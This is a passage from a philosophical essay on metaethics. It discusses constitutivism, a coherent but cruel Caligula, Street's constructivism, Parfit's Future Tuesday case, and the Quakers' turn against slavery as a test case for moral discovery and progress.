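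Other constitutivists think it is a mistake to rely on the claim that agency is inescapable. In *The Shmagency Question*, Silverstein (2015) observes that people escape agency every night when they fall asleep. He can leave his office only by doing something in it, such as standing up, but that doesn't make the office inescapable. Enoch had also pointed out that inescapability doesn't give anything authority, since a man falling from a great height can't stop, but this gives him no reason to fall.

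Silverstein argues instead that only beings who can act for reasons *have* reasons. A sleeping person has no reason to wake up, because she can't act for a reason until she is awake. So there are no reasons for a shmagent to ask about. An agent can sensibly ask whether to remain one, as a soldier does when he wonders whether to throw himself on a grenade. But the norms of agency can settle the question, even if the answer is that he should give up his life. A country's laws keep their authority over residents even though they sometimes permit or require a resident to leave. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* similarly argues that the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if nobody had a reason to be an agent.

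These replies seem to defeat Enoch's objection as he first stated it. But Silverstein assumes that being a reason *just is* being suitably related to the aim of agency. A realist can ask, as Moore did about pleasure, whether what serves that aim is worth doing. Constitutivists may say that the two properties are identical even though the question seems open, but then they, like naturalists, need an argument for the identity.

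The replies also work best if agency requires very little. Ferrero defends only a general idea of agency as the capacity to act for reasons and to ask for and give them, and he doesn't try to derive moral norms from it. Kieran Setiya doubts that the aim of action is substantial enough to yield many norms. But Korsgaard needs agency to require a great deal. She thinks that a member of the Mafia cannot coherently justify his way of life, because it conflicts with the value of humanity. Yet he makes plans, weighs reasons and keeps his word to his friends, so he seems to be an agent in Ferrero's sense. If Korsgaard replies that he is a defective agent, he can ask why he should be a better one. She can't answer that agency is inescapable, because the only agency he can't escape is the minimal kind he already has.

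Velleman's aim is hard to escape but gives Ruth and Daniel little help. Telling the truth makes sense to Ruth given the honest life she has tried to lead, and lying makes just as much sense to Daniel given how he has always looked after his uncle.

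## The coherent Caligula: consistent agents with terrible values

Values can make sense to the person who holds them and still be dreadful. Comparing someone who lacks coherence in a small matter with someone who has it completely helps show how far coherence can guide an agent.

Maya owns a painting, A, and a dealer owns two others, B and C. She prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and she will pay £1 to swap a painting for one she prefers. The dealer offers her C for A, then B for C, then A for B. After three trades she has the painting she started with and £3 less.

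Each trade looked like an improvement to Maya, but together they left her worse off by her own standards. That is a sign that something is wrong, and she can notice it without a theory of value. However, her loss doesn't show which preference to change. If she reverses her preference between C and A, she will rank the paintings A, B, C. Reversing one of the others gives B, C, A or C, A, B. All three rankings are equally coherent, and each keeps two of her three original preferences. She could also keep her circular preferences and stop trading.

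The second agent is an imaginary version of the Roman emperor Caligula, whom Allan Gibbard described in a 1999 essay on Korsgaard. This Caligula aims to make other people suffer as much as possible. He knows all the relevant facts, can imagine his victims' pain vividly, and never acts against his aim. No dealer could do to him what the dealer did to Maya, and by his own standards his life is going well.

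### Why expected utility theory cannot help him

Expected utility theory is the standard account of coherent preferences. An agent must be able to compare any two options, and her preferences must not run in a circle. If she prefers A to B, she must also prefer a gamble that might give her A to an otherwise identical gamble that might give her B. A further condition, roughly, is that she does not treat any outcome as infinitely better or worse than another. If she meets these conditions, we can give every outcome a number, its utility (u), so that she always prefers the option with the highest expected utility. This is the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability (p):

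EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + …

Suppose Caligula's utility is the number of people he tortures. One plan is certain to give him 10 victims, and another has an equal chance of giving him 30 or none. He chooses the second, because its expected utility is 15. A kind person who counts each victim as −1 would compare −10 with −15 and choose the first plan.

If we multiply all of Caligula's utilities by −1, we get an agent who disagrees with him about every choice. She meets the conditions if he does, because they still hold when we reverse every preference at once. So these conditions cannot favour kindness over cruelty.

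A moral theory can also meet every requirement of coherence without yielding a single attractive moral judgement, according to *Coherence and Models for Moral Theorizing* (2014). The paper's example of a coherent theory is traditional utilitarianism, whose one principle, roughly "maximize the Good", resolves every conflict within the theory. A theory whose one principle was "maximize suffering" would resolve its conflicts in the same way.

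Expected utility theory also gives Caligula no reason to look for better criteria, and it may give him a reason not to. Suppose he expects to torture another 1,000 people, and reading a certain novel has a one in ten chance of making him kind enough to stop. Reading it would reduce his expected number of victims by 100, so he won't read it unless it would also make him a much better torturer. He might act differently if he also wanted his aim to be correct, but the theory doesn't require him to have that preference.

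### Is he making a mistake?

A realist says Caligula is mistaken, because his victims' suffering gives him a reason to stop, whatever he thinks about it. Most people react to the case this way. Hopster (2017), in *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity*, quotes Michael Bratman's view that ordinary thinking about reasons supports Gibbard, who denied that Caligula has a reason to torture.

The realist then has to explain how Caligula could find out that his values are wrong, since he already sees and imagines everything that moves other people to pity. A realist might point out that nearly everyone disagrees with Caligula, and that his upbringing explains his values without any reference to moral truth. This should trouble a Caligula who believed he had *discovered* that suffering is good, but Gibbard's Caligula doesn't need to believe he has discovered anything. Even a Caligula who did believe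 this would gain a reason to doubt his values but no reason to be kind, and he could raise a similar doubt about values that natural selection has shaped.

The realist can answer that some people are unable to discover some facts. Julius Caesar had an exact number of hairs on his head when he died, but nobody can now find out what it was. This is a fair defence of the claim that Caligula is wrong. It is less comforting for anyone who wonders whether her own values are mistaken, since she might be as unable to find out as he is.

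Hopster doubts that ordinary thinking favours the realist as clearly as philosophers assume. In a study by Jennifer Wright and colleagues, participants treated the question of robbing a bank to pay for a holiday as objective in 60% to 85% of cases, but the question of early abortion in only 15%. Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues found that people became more relativist as they considered individuals from more distant ways of life, including aliens. Hopster suggests that people might see an ideally coherent Caligula as a kind of alien and not call him mistaken. He acknowledges that nobody has tested this, and people's opinions about the case could be wrong anyway.

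A Kantian constructivist says that Gibbard's Caligula cannot be fully coherent, because valuing anything commits an agent to valuing everyone's humanity, as Korsgaard argues. If Korsgaard is right, Caligula could become coherent only by giving up his cruelty, since he couldn't stop valuing his own humanity. Coherence would then leave him fewer options than it leaves Maya, who can escape her circle in several ways.

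Nobody can show Caligula this incoherence the way the dealer could show Maya hers. To see it, he would have to accept a long argument, including the disputed claim that his victims' reasons are also reasons for him. If he rejects that claim, none of his plans fail and he loses nothing he cares about. The Kantian may still be right that he is incoherent, but nothing in his experience would suggest it to him.

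### Street's Humean constructivism

Street accepts that a coherent Caligula is possible and that he has reason to do what he does. She starts from the practical point of view, the standpoint of any creature that takes some things to be good or bad, required or optional. In *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?* (2010), she argues that this standpoint, rather than a procedure, defines constructivism. On the definition that Guardo quotes in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, a consideration is a reason for someone to act if her judgement that it is one withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of her other judgements about reasons.

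The scrutiny follows from what it is to make such judgements. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* explains this with an example adapted from Street. Someone thinks she has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately but doesn't realise that she can only get there by plane. She has a reason to take the plane, because her judgement implicitly included the judgement that she has reason to take whatever means are necessary. If she knew that flying was the only way and sincerely denied having any reason to fly, Street would say that she had not really judged that she must get to Rome.

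When an agent's judgements conflict, the deeper one determines what the agent has reason to do. In another of Street's examples, a woman thinks she has conclusive reason to eat a bowl of chilli and also to live a long and healthy life. The chilli contains nuts, to which she is allergic. Many of her other judgements support the judgement about a long life and depend on it, so she has reason not to eat the chilli.

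Hopster imagines Laura, who orders bluefin tuna because her parents always did. She knows the species is endangered and thinks nobody should eat endangered animals, but she doesn't connect the two when she orders. Her own standpoint already gives her a reason to order something else. Hopster adds that she could be mistaken even if she had never thought about the matter, provided she values being imaginative.

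The view is "Humean" because no particular values follow from the practical point of view as such. As Mitchell (2023) puts it in *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, values come from the agent's own evaluations and the relevant facts. On this view, if Caligula's judgement that he should torture people survives scrutiny from all his other judgements, it is true.

This doesn't mean that others should let him do it. Their reasons depend on their own standpoints, which give nearly all of them a strong reason to stop him. Hopster adds that a constructivist can still call some moral judgements more objective than others, because they follow from a wider variety of standpoints. "Torture is wrong" might follow from almost every human standpoint, though not from Caligula's. Hopster thinks it may be most sensible not to regard such a creature as a moral agent.

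On this view we can hate what Caligula does, call him cruel and lock him up, but we cannot say that he has overlooked a reason. This limitation makes little practical difference in dealing with him, since the realist has no argument that would move him either. It matters more to someone who fears that she would still resemble him in some respect even if she were fully informed and coherent.

Hopster replies that hardly anyone reaches that state. The historical Caligula had a reputation for killing on a whim and was probably mistaken by his own standards. An ideally coherent Caligula would be, in Street's words, more like "an interesting visitor from another planet" than a human being. That may be true of someone who wants only to cause suffering, but it is harder to say of people with less extreme values.

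Hopster discusses such a case, taken from an objection by Jaeger, in which a former member of the Ku Klux Klan now despises his old racism. If his old values would have led him to reject that racism on reflection, Street can say that he was mistaken at the time. If they would not, Hopster thinks the man would be confused to criticise his younger self for missing a reason he could never have found. But the man may instead think that his old values were vile however well they fitted together, and on Street's view he can say this only from his present standpoint.

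Mitchell, who defends Humean constructivism, suggests modifying it to count only the evaluations people hold during "peak experiences", such as the boundless love for all conscious creatures that someone might feel while watching the sunrise from the top of Kilimanjaro. This might solve the problem for a Caligula who had such moments. But he might have his moments of greatest joy and insight at executions, and Mitchell would need a reason other than their cruelty to exclude them.

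### Pain on Tuesdays

Derek Parfit described a less frightening example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man cares about his future pleasures and pains as other people do, except for those that fall on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a much milder pain on Wednesday. He knows that the agony will hurt as much on Tuesday as it would on any other day, and he makes no mistake in reasoning. Parfit still thought his preference was irrational. If so, coherence is not enough even for deciding what to want for oneself.

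Street answered in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) that the man seems less absurd once we describe him fully. The philosopher Richard Chappell describes her two versions of him in a blog post, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). In the first, his indifference ends when Tuesday begins. He has booked an agonising operation for that day, and at midnight he is horrified and tries to cancel it. His earlier and later selves conflict, almost as if a different agent took over his body once a week.

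In the second version, he stays indifferent on Tuesday itself. Street calls this man Indy and supposes that some odd evolutionary history has given him a weekly cycle. On Tuesdays he feels pain but is detached from it, as a Buddhist monk might be when walking over hot coals. He doesn't suffer in the ordinary way, so scheduling his operations for Tuesdays is no longer obviously irrational.

Chappell objects that Indy has only the ordinary preference for being in pain when it will bother him least, and so isn't really indifferent to Tuesdays. If Indy were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday by noticing that he no longer minded pain. Parfit's man, by contrast, is supposed to care about the day itself. Chappell therefore offers Indy a choice between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday. A machine would produce the suffering and make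 Tuesday's feel exactly as it would on any other day, if necessary by convincing him that it is Wednesday. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, but if he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit's man.

Chappell's objection seems right. Street makes the man less absurd by giving him a reason everyone recognises, which is that he won't suffer much. She could reply that the man who chooses Tuesday is so unlike us that our intuitions about him are poor evidence, as Hopster says of Caligula. But her strategy of filling in the details works even less well for Caligula. The more fully we describe what he does, the worse it seems, because his victims do suffer.

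### What a less coherent agent should do

Street's view has a stranger consequence for agents like Maya. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* describes someone who judges both that she ought to have the soup rather than the salad and that she ought to have the salad rather than the soup. She holds both judgements equally firmly and knows that she can't have both dishes. Street would say that she has not genuinely made either judgement. If so, neither judgement can give her a reason, and she seems to have no reason to choose either dish, however good they are.

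The same would apply to Maya if she noticed her circle and held every preference in it equally firmly. She would have no reason to prefer any of the paintings, while Caligula had excellent reasons to torture people. This makes coherence look very important for an agent who wants to have any reasons, but it doesn't help Maya decide how to become coherent.

What she should do depends on what facts about value there are. The computer engineer Wei Dai distinguishes six possibilities in an online essay, *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*, and says he is uncertain which is true. Suppose Maya's circle concerns values instead of paintings, so that she ranks honesty above kindness, kindness above loyalty, and loyalty above honesty. The left column summarises Dai's possibilities, and the right column gives the advice that seems to follow for her.

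| Possibility | What Maya should do |
|---|---|
| 1. There are facts about what preferences everyone should have, and most intelligent beings come to share them. | Look for those facts first, since a consistent ranking may still be wrong. |
| 2. There are facts about what everyone should value. Most beings have a part of the mind that can discover them, but it doesn't fully control what they do. | Give that part more influence before she settles on a ranking. |
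| 3. There are no such facts, but there are facts about how to turn emotions, drives, vague intuitions and circular preferences into consistent preferences. | Find out the right way to convert her circle into a ranking. |
| 4. There are no facts of either kind, but each person's reflection leads to one result. | Keep reflecting, without worrying much about where she starts. |
| 5. Reflection can lead the same person to different results. | Be careful how she reflects if she minds where she ends up, since no result is the right one. |
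| 6. There are no normative facts at all, even about what is rational. | Get rid of the circle only if it bothers her. |

The third possibility is the least familiar. Dai finds it plausible because it would be strange if there were facts about what is rational but none about how to become rational. This might not be so strange, since logic has a similar gap. Someone who believes three things that cannot all be true can tell from logic that she must give one up, but not which one. She normally looks at the evidence to decide. Maya would need something that played the part of evidence, and Dai doesn't say what it is. Street's rule that deeper judgements take priority might be a fact about how to become rational, but it can't help someone whose conflicting judgements are equally deep.

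If the third possibility is true, Maya could reflect carefully, reach a stable ranking and still have the wrong values *for her*. In the discussion below the essay, Dai agrees that someone could go wrong in this way even if her method of reflection always produced the same result. Caligula might have made the same kind of mistake. Suppose that at fifteen he enjoyed cruelty but sometimes felt sick with pity, and he became coherent by training himself out of the pity. His present values are consistent, but he may have converted his early feelings into preferences in the wrong way. He would then be mistaken even if there were no facts about what everyone should value.

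On the fifth possibility, Caligula cannot have made that mistake. Dai suggests that the result of someone's reflection might depend, for example, on whether she drank a cup of coffee before she started. If reflection is that sensitive, a small change in circumstances might have made Caligula kind. Yet Dai says that agents who are already rational could still call their preferences their real values, which would include the adult Caligula but not the boy who felt pity.

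### When coherence entrenches an error

Laura and the young Caligula both became more coherent by giving up one side of a conflict. This helped Laura because she kept her respect for endangered species, which was worth more than her habit of ordering tuna. It harmed the people Caligula later met, and perhaps Caligula himself, because he kept the wrong side. To choose the right side, an agent would already need some idea of which attitudes were better.

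One of the two kinds of mistake is also easier to reverse than the other. If the young Caligula had put up with his mixed feelings for another year, he could still have made himself coherent afterwards. Once he had got rid of his pity, he had no conflict left to make him question his values, and he had a reason to avoid any book that might bring the pity back. So an agent who is unsure of her values has a good reason to delay, particularly if the easiest way to make them consistent is to stop feeling something.

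The delay usually does Maya little harm, because she can protect her money by refusing to trade while she thinks. Feldman and Hazlett, in *Fitting Inconsistency and Reasonable Irresolution*, go further and argue that ambivalence, by which they mean unresolved inconsistent desire, is sometimes appropriate.

Ruth has less time because her uncle is waiting for an answer. But she can tell him the truth without deciding that honesty always matters more than kindness. If she still wishes afterwards that she had comforted him, she will have some reason to reconsider the question.

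## The Quakers and slavery: a historical candidate for moral discovery

Lasting unease about writing a bill of sale for a black woman helped turn John Woolman against slavery. The New Jersey shopkeeper he worked for had sold her to an elderly man who, like Woolman, belonged to the Society of Friends, or Quakers, and told Woolman to write the bill. Woolman wrote it, but he told both men that he believed slaveholding was inconsistent with Christianity. He tells the story in the *Journal of John Woolman*, in a chapter that ends in 1742, when he was in his early twenties.

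He went on feeling that he should have refused. When a young Quaker later asked him to write a similar document, he refused. The young man admitted that he was not entirely comfortable keeping slaves either, but said that someone had given the woman to his wife.

On the day of the sale, Woolman's attention changed because he had to help sell a particular woman. He does not seem to have learned a new fact or adopted a new principle that day. He had grown up among slaveholders, and he already thought that Christians should treat others as they would want others to treat them.

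Woolman's sympathy grew as he travelled. In 1746 he returned from a journey through Maryland, Virginia and North Carolina, and the *Extract from the Journals of John Woolman* describes how uneasy he felt when he lodged free with people who "lived in ease on the hard labour of their slaves". He felt easier where the masters worked too and treated their slaves better. This suggests that he was responding to what he saw, and that sympathy was an imperfect guide, since the better-treated slaves were no freer.

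### Seventy years between argument and action

Other Quakers had argued against slavery before Woolman was born. In February 1688, a group in Germantown, near Philadelphia, issued the first known statement in British North America that condemned slavery and called for its abolition. They argued that slavery was theft and broke the Golden Rule, according to the Schlager Group, a reference publisher.

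The Quaker meetings that received the statement only passed it on or postponed it. Milestone Documents' *A Minute against Slavery, Addressed to Germantown Monthly Meeting* quotes the meeting at Burlington, which declined to give a judgement because slavery had "so General a Relation to many other Parts". Many Quakers had business or relatives in slaveholding regions. A historian on the history website Bunk concludes that only a very small minority of Quakers rejected slavery in the seventeenth century.

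The critics continued anyway, and by 1750 there were at least fifteen such statements in Britain and its colonies, nearly all by Quakers. In 1738 Benjamin Lay came to the Philadelphia Yearly Meeting, the main Quaker assembly in the region, with a bladder of red juice under his cloak. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, he told his audience that slavery took the slave's lifeblood, then pierced the bladder and splashed them. He had once kidnapped a Quaker child to show what abduction did to African families. Lay was trying to make slaveholders feel what they already knew, but the Quakers disowned him.

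Woolman was gentler. He visited slaveholders in their homes for years, and in 1754 he published *Some Considerations on the Keeping of Negroes*. Circumstances were also changing. EBSCO notes that German immigrants who needed work removed the demand for slave labour in the Middle Colonies, so freeing slaves probably cost owners less than it once had. In 1756 war on the Pennsylvania frontier led the Quakers to give up control of the colony's government, which Friends Journal's *Philadelphia Yearly Meeting, 1758* treats as background to what followed.

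In 1758 the Yearly Meeting ruled that members who bought or sold slaves could not hold leadership positions. It also appointed committees to visit slaveholders and persuade them that they were doing wrong. By Woolman's account, nobody at the meeting openly defended slaveholding in general. Some members wanted to wait for God to open a way, and Woolman answered that it was no time for delay.

Slaveholders could still be Quakers. In 1774 the meeting forbade members to buy or sell slaves and told owners to free them at the earliest opportunity. Two years later, according to AM Digital, an archive publisher, it directed Quakers to disown anyone who refused.

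The principle had hardly changed since 1688. More Quakers paid attention to slavery, some felt more sympathy for enslaved people, and opposing slavery became easier. White critics also gained a hearing, but enslaved people themselves had no part in the decision. It is hard to say which change mattered most because they happened together.

### Old principles and willed ignorance

In *The Idea of Moral Progress* (1999), the philosopher Michele Moody-Adams argues that people usually make moral progress by deepening their grasp of moral ideas they already have and putting that understanding into practice. On this view, the Quakers came to see what the Golden Rule required of them rather than discovering a new criterion of value.

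She also doubts that slaveholders were innocently ignorant. People often choose not to know what they could and should know, which she calls *affected ignorance*. The Burlington meeting may be an example, since it declined to examine the Germantown argument. The young man who accepted a slave for his wife had doubts but did not pursue them.

This fits the Quakers better than it fits slaveholders who already had a defense of slavery. Some of those slaveholders said the Golden Rule required them to treat a slave as they would want a master to treat them if they were slaves, which is compatible with keeping slaves. The rule itself gives no reason to think that it applies to the whole relationship and not only to how people behave within it, so someone who rejects this reading needs to find that reason elsewhere.

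Realists and constructivists can both accept Moody-Adams's description. A constructivist such as Street can say that the Quakers were mistaken by their own standards, like Laura with her tuna. A realist can say that those standards were correct and the Quakers had been slow to apply them. They disagree about a slaveholder whose other values really did support slavery, and the Quakers' history provides little evidence about such a case.

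### Solving a problem

In *The Ethical Project* (2011), Philip Kitcher describes moral progress as problem-solving rather than discovery, a view he calls *pragmatic naturalism*. As Hopster (2019) summarises it in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, the view starts from the claim that people first developed rules because they needed to cooperate but often failed to respond to one another's needs. Once they could discuss the rules, they could take ethics in directions that evolution had not determined.

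Kitcher counts a change as progress if it solves these problems better, and he explains moral truth in terms of progress. Roughly, a moral claim is true if people would keep accepting it through every further progressive change. On this view, Woolman noticed a severe failure to respond to other people and helped his community correct it. He did not need to detect a fact that existed before anyone had ethical rules.

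Woolman's *Journal* gives this some support, since it describes recurring unease and many difficult conversations, but little like a proof or an observation of wrongness. (Woolman himself would have said that God was guiding him.) The difficulty is saying whose problems count. The masters in a society might cooperate very well with one another by forcing everyone else to work. If Kitcher calls this a poor solution because it ignores the slaves, he seems to rely on the judgement that the slaves matter, which the masters deny.

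He can reply that ethics began as a remedy for unresponsiveness among people who lived together, and that slaves lived in their masters' households. This is a good reply to a master who claims to be continuing the same project, but it is less useful to an agent who wants to know why she should judge values by the original purpose of rules.

### Testing freedom

Elizabeth Anderson gives more weight to conflict. She thinks that slaveholders' power biased their moral judgement and that their own reflection would have left most of the bias in place. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson 2014) begins with William Brisbane, a South Carolina slaveholder. In 1835 an argument by the philosopher Francis Wayland shook his confidence in slavery, but he kept justifying it and only later became an abolitionist.

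In *Moral Bias and Corrective Practices* (2015), Anderson argues that reflective equilibrium did not clearly favour the abolitionists. Many white abolitionists shared the slaveholders' racist assumptions, their respect for authority and their reliance on the Bible, which regulates slavery without forbidding it. A slaveholder could therefore bring his principles and judgements into agreement without giving up his slaves.

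Her British evidence includes John Newton, who commanded slave ships in the 1750s and later wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace". According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, Newton was deeply religious at the time and had no scruples about the trade. He looked back on it with horror only after the abolitionist movement had begun to challenge it seriously. Few people had seen the trade more closely, so he can hardly have lacked information about the suffering it caused.

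HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) describes how the movement went beyond argument, with petitions reaching Parliament from all over Britain and people of different classes and religions boycotting sugar grown by slaves. The British public also began to hear from formerly enslaved people such as Olaudah Equiano, whose 1789 autobiography ran to nine editions in his lifetime, according to the online magazine Seen & Unseen. A conservative reaction to the French Revolution halted the campaign for a time, but activists persisted and enslaved people kept resisting. Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807 and slavery itself in 1833.

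Anderson thinks emancipation then tested some of the claims people had made about it. Defenders of slavery had predicted that freed people would not work unless forced and would take violent revenge. These were factual predictions, and slaveholders had been able to keep believing them partly because nobody had tested them. In Jamaica, where full freedom came in 1838, there was no general massacre, and freed people did work. But many of them preferred to farm their own land, and the sugar estates suffered.

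Whether the experiment had succeeded depended on whether its goal was sugar production for planters or independent farms for families. Gabriel (2023), in *The Experiment and Its Challenges*, says that the West Indian economies faltered in the 1840s as former slaves asserted their rights as workers, and that this made American abolitionists examine the limits of their ideas about free labour.

Anderson argues that experiments of this kind correct bias better when everyone they affect helps to design and interpret them. In Haiti, Jamaica and the United States, the freed people's demands led to more freedom than the moral arguments of many white abolitionists would have. Some of those abolitionists' ideas about what should replace slavery came from employers. The experience also partly corrected racist beliefs about black people.

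One could object that Anderson's method assumes what it is meant to show, because giving everyone affected a say presupposes that they all count. But there is also a reason to include them that does not depend on their moral status. Freed people knew things about slavery and their own plans that nobody else knew, and an investigator who ignores the best-placed witnesses is investigating badly. This reason would have exposed a slaveholder's errors about the witnesses, but it would not have made him care about what they wanted.

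Contention can also produce worse views. After the Civil War, white southerners in the United States organised, campaigned and used violence to take political rights from freed people, and for decades they largely succeeded. Winning a conflict is therefore no evidence of being right. Anderson can reply that they won by excluding the people they harmed, and that she would expect bias to persist when those people are excluded.

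### The argument from convergence

Abolition was one of several changes in the same direction. Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, argues that realism explains them best. Murder rates in Europe fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. No country in 1800 was a genuine democracy by modern standards, but about half are now. Women gained the vote, governments gave up judicial torture, and slavery is now illegal everywhere.

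Huemer calls the common direction "liberal", meaning that people increasingly recognise one another as moral equals, respect individual dignity and oppose needless violence. He thinks biological evolution is too slow to explain this. Racist laws in the American South lasted until the 1960s, and no gene for racism disappeared in that decade. He also thinks it would be a strange coincidence if slavery became unprofitable, war less glorious and votes for women more popular for unrelated reasons.

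His own explanation is that people can grasp moral truths by intuition, though fallibly. Culture and self-interest distort most people's judgement, but some are a little less biased than their neighbours and move a short way towards the truth. John Locke, for example, defended toleration for other religions but not for atheists. Later reformers then build on the progress that earlier ones made.

Huemer does not claim that injustice causes anything. He says that it makes abolition predictable:

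1. People's moral beliefs tend to become more accurate over time.
2. Slavery is seriously unjust.
3. So people would probably come to regard it as seriously unjust.
4. People tend to abolish what they generally regard as seriously unjust.
5. So they would probably abolish slavery.

The argument depends mostly on the first premise. Huemer supports that premise by comparing ethics with mathematics, but he does not try to answer Field's challenge to explain how people could be reliable about either.

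Hopster replies that the changes are less independent than Huemer suggests. Campaigners for women's rights borrowed arguments and tactics from campaigners against slavery. Countries copied, traded with and put pressure on one another. Many also became richer and better educated and faced similar problems at similar times. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 followed a war they had all experienced, and governments negotiated its text together.

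Hopster also explains how reasoning could contribute without detecting independent truths. People dislike being inconsistent, so someone who respects the interests of her own group and cannot find a relevant difference between its members and outsiders is under pressure to respect outsiders too. He admits that consistency could just as well lead her to respect fewer people. The outcome depends on her other attitudes, her experience and the people she has to answer.

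Convergence is much stronger evidence when the cases are independent. Suppose a country is twice as likely to abolish slavery if people can detect moral truths as it is if they cannot. Ten independent abolitions would then favour detection by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If nine of the countries simply copied the first, the ten abolitions together would favour it by a factor of only 2.

The historian Christopher Brown thinks abolition was closer to contingent than inevitable. Many civilisations kept slaves, and people sometimes questioned the practice. But according to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed him, there was no lasting and successful moral campaign against slavery before the British movement of the eighteenth century. If abolition had been inevitable, we would expect several such movements to have arisen separately. In another interview, *Making Sense of Moral Change*,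 Brown traces the British campaign to circumstances that the American Revolution and its aftermath created. After abolition, Britain used its navy to suppress the slave trade elsewhere.

### What the record can decide

The two explanations lead to somewhat different expectations:

| | Huemer: people detect moral truths | Hopster: no independent truths are needed | What happened with slavery |
|---|---|---|---|
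| Origin | Many societies reach the same view, some of them separately | Societies influence one another and face similar conditions | One lasting movement spread, with the help of British power |
| Timing | Change follows moral insight, perhaps slowly | Change follows new conditions and new participants | Quakers had the arguments by 1688 but acted from 1758 |
| Leaders | People who are less biased than their neighbours | Groups demanding their due, and people who press for consistency | Woolman, Lay, Equiano, petitioners and rebels |
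| Reversals | Bias sometimes returns | Values can move in any direction | Legal freedom lasted, but racist laws followed it in places |

The origin and timing of the Quakers' opposition to slavery seem to favour Hopster's view. He cites Nigel Pleasants, who argues that the moral case against slavery was familiar well before abolition and that campaigners succeeded once wage labour offered a workable alternative. The arrival of German workers in the Middle Colonies fits this pattern, as does the Quakers' long delay, although they may have needed the time to overcome their biases, as Huemer would say.

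Woolman only partly fits Huemer's account of a reformer. He was less willing than his neighbours to let custom and convenience decide the matter. But Huemer expects reformers to move only a short distance from their society's norms, and the Germantown Quakers had condemned slavery outright when almost everyone around them accepted it. The meetings, by contrast, moved in short steps, possibly to avoid quarrelling with rich members.

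Both explanations can fit most of the evidence. Huemer can attribute any delay or reversal to bias. Hopster considers it a strength that his explanation covers both convergence and divergence, but an explanation that would fit either result gains less support from the one that occurred. He also grants that the liberal trend partly reflects which cases people choose and their Western perspective in choosing them. If hierarchical values had spread around the world instead, someone raised with them might have cited that trend as evidence that hierarchy was correct.

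Hopster's evidence counts mainly against Huemer's appeal to intuition. It counts much less against naturalist realism, since Boyd already expects moral insight to come only once new institutions are in place. The historical record can therefore make it less likely that reformers reached moral truths by intuition alone, but it cannot show whether the changes that did shift people's views brought them closer to moral truth.

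Past agreement is also a poor guide to whether agreement will continue, because it may have depended on pressures that later societies will not share, such as the need to trade with one another and keep the peace. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that even a technologically advanced society with time to reflect would probably not converge on the correct moral view.

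### Errors that other people find

Woolman began to object without a movement behind him, so a person can sometimes notice a serious moral error by paying attention to what troubles them. But he had grown up in a community where others had protested for fifty years, and his unease had little effect until he visited people in their homes to talk about it. A conscience and plenty of time to think were not enough for Newton or Brisbane.

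An isolated reasoner is least able to find errors that benefit her and concern people she never has to answer. She can check whether her beliefs are consistent, but she cannot discover by reflection what those people know or which of her questions they would consider misguided. Deferring to a wise friend may not help if the friend belongs to the same group. She needs to hear from the people her values affect, and some of them need to be able to refuse her.

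Eleanor cannot use this method fully, because pigs can resist but cannot petition, publish accounts of their lives or say what an experiment has shown. She has to rely on people who study pigs or speak for them, and who may be biased. Ruth and Daniel are better placed because they can ask people who are dying, though so far they have argued about what a dying man needs without doing so. Before their uncle asked about his son, he could have told them whether he wanted the truth.
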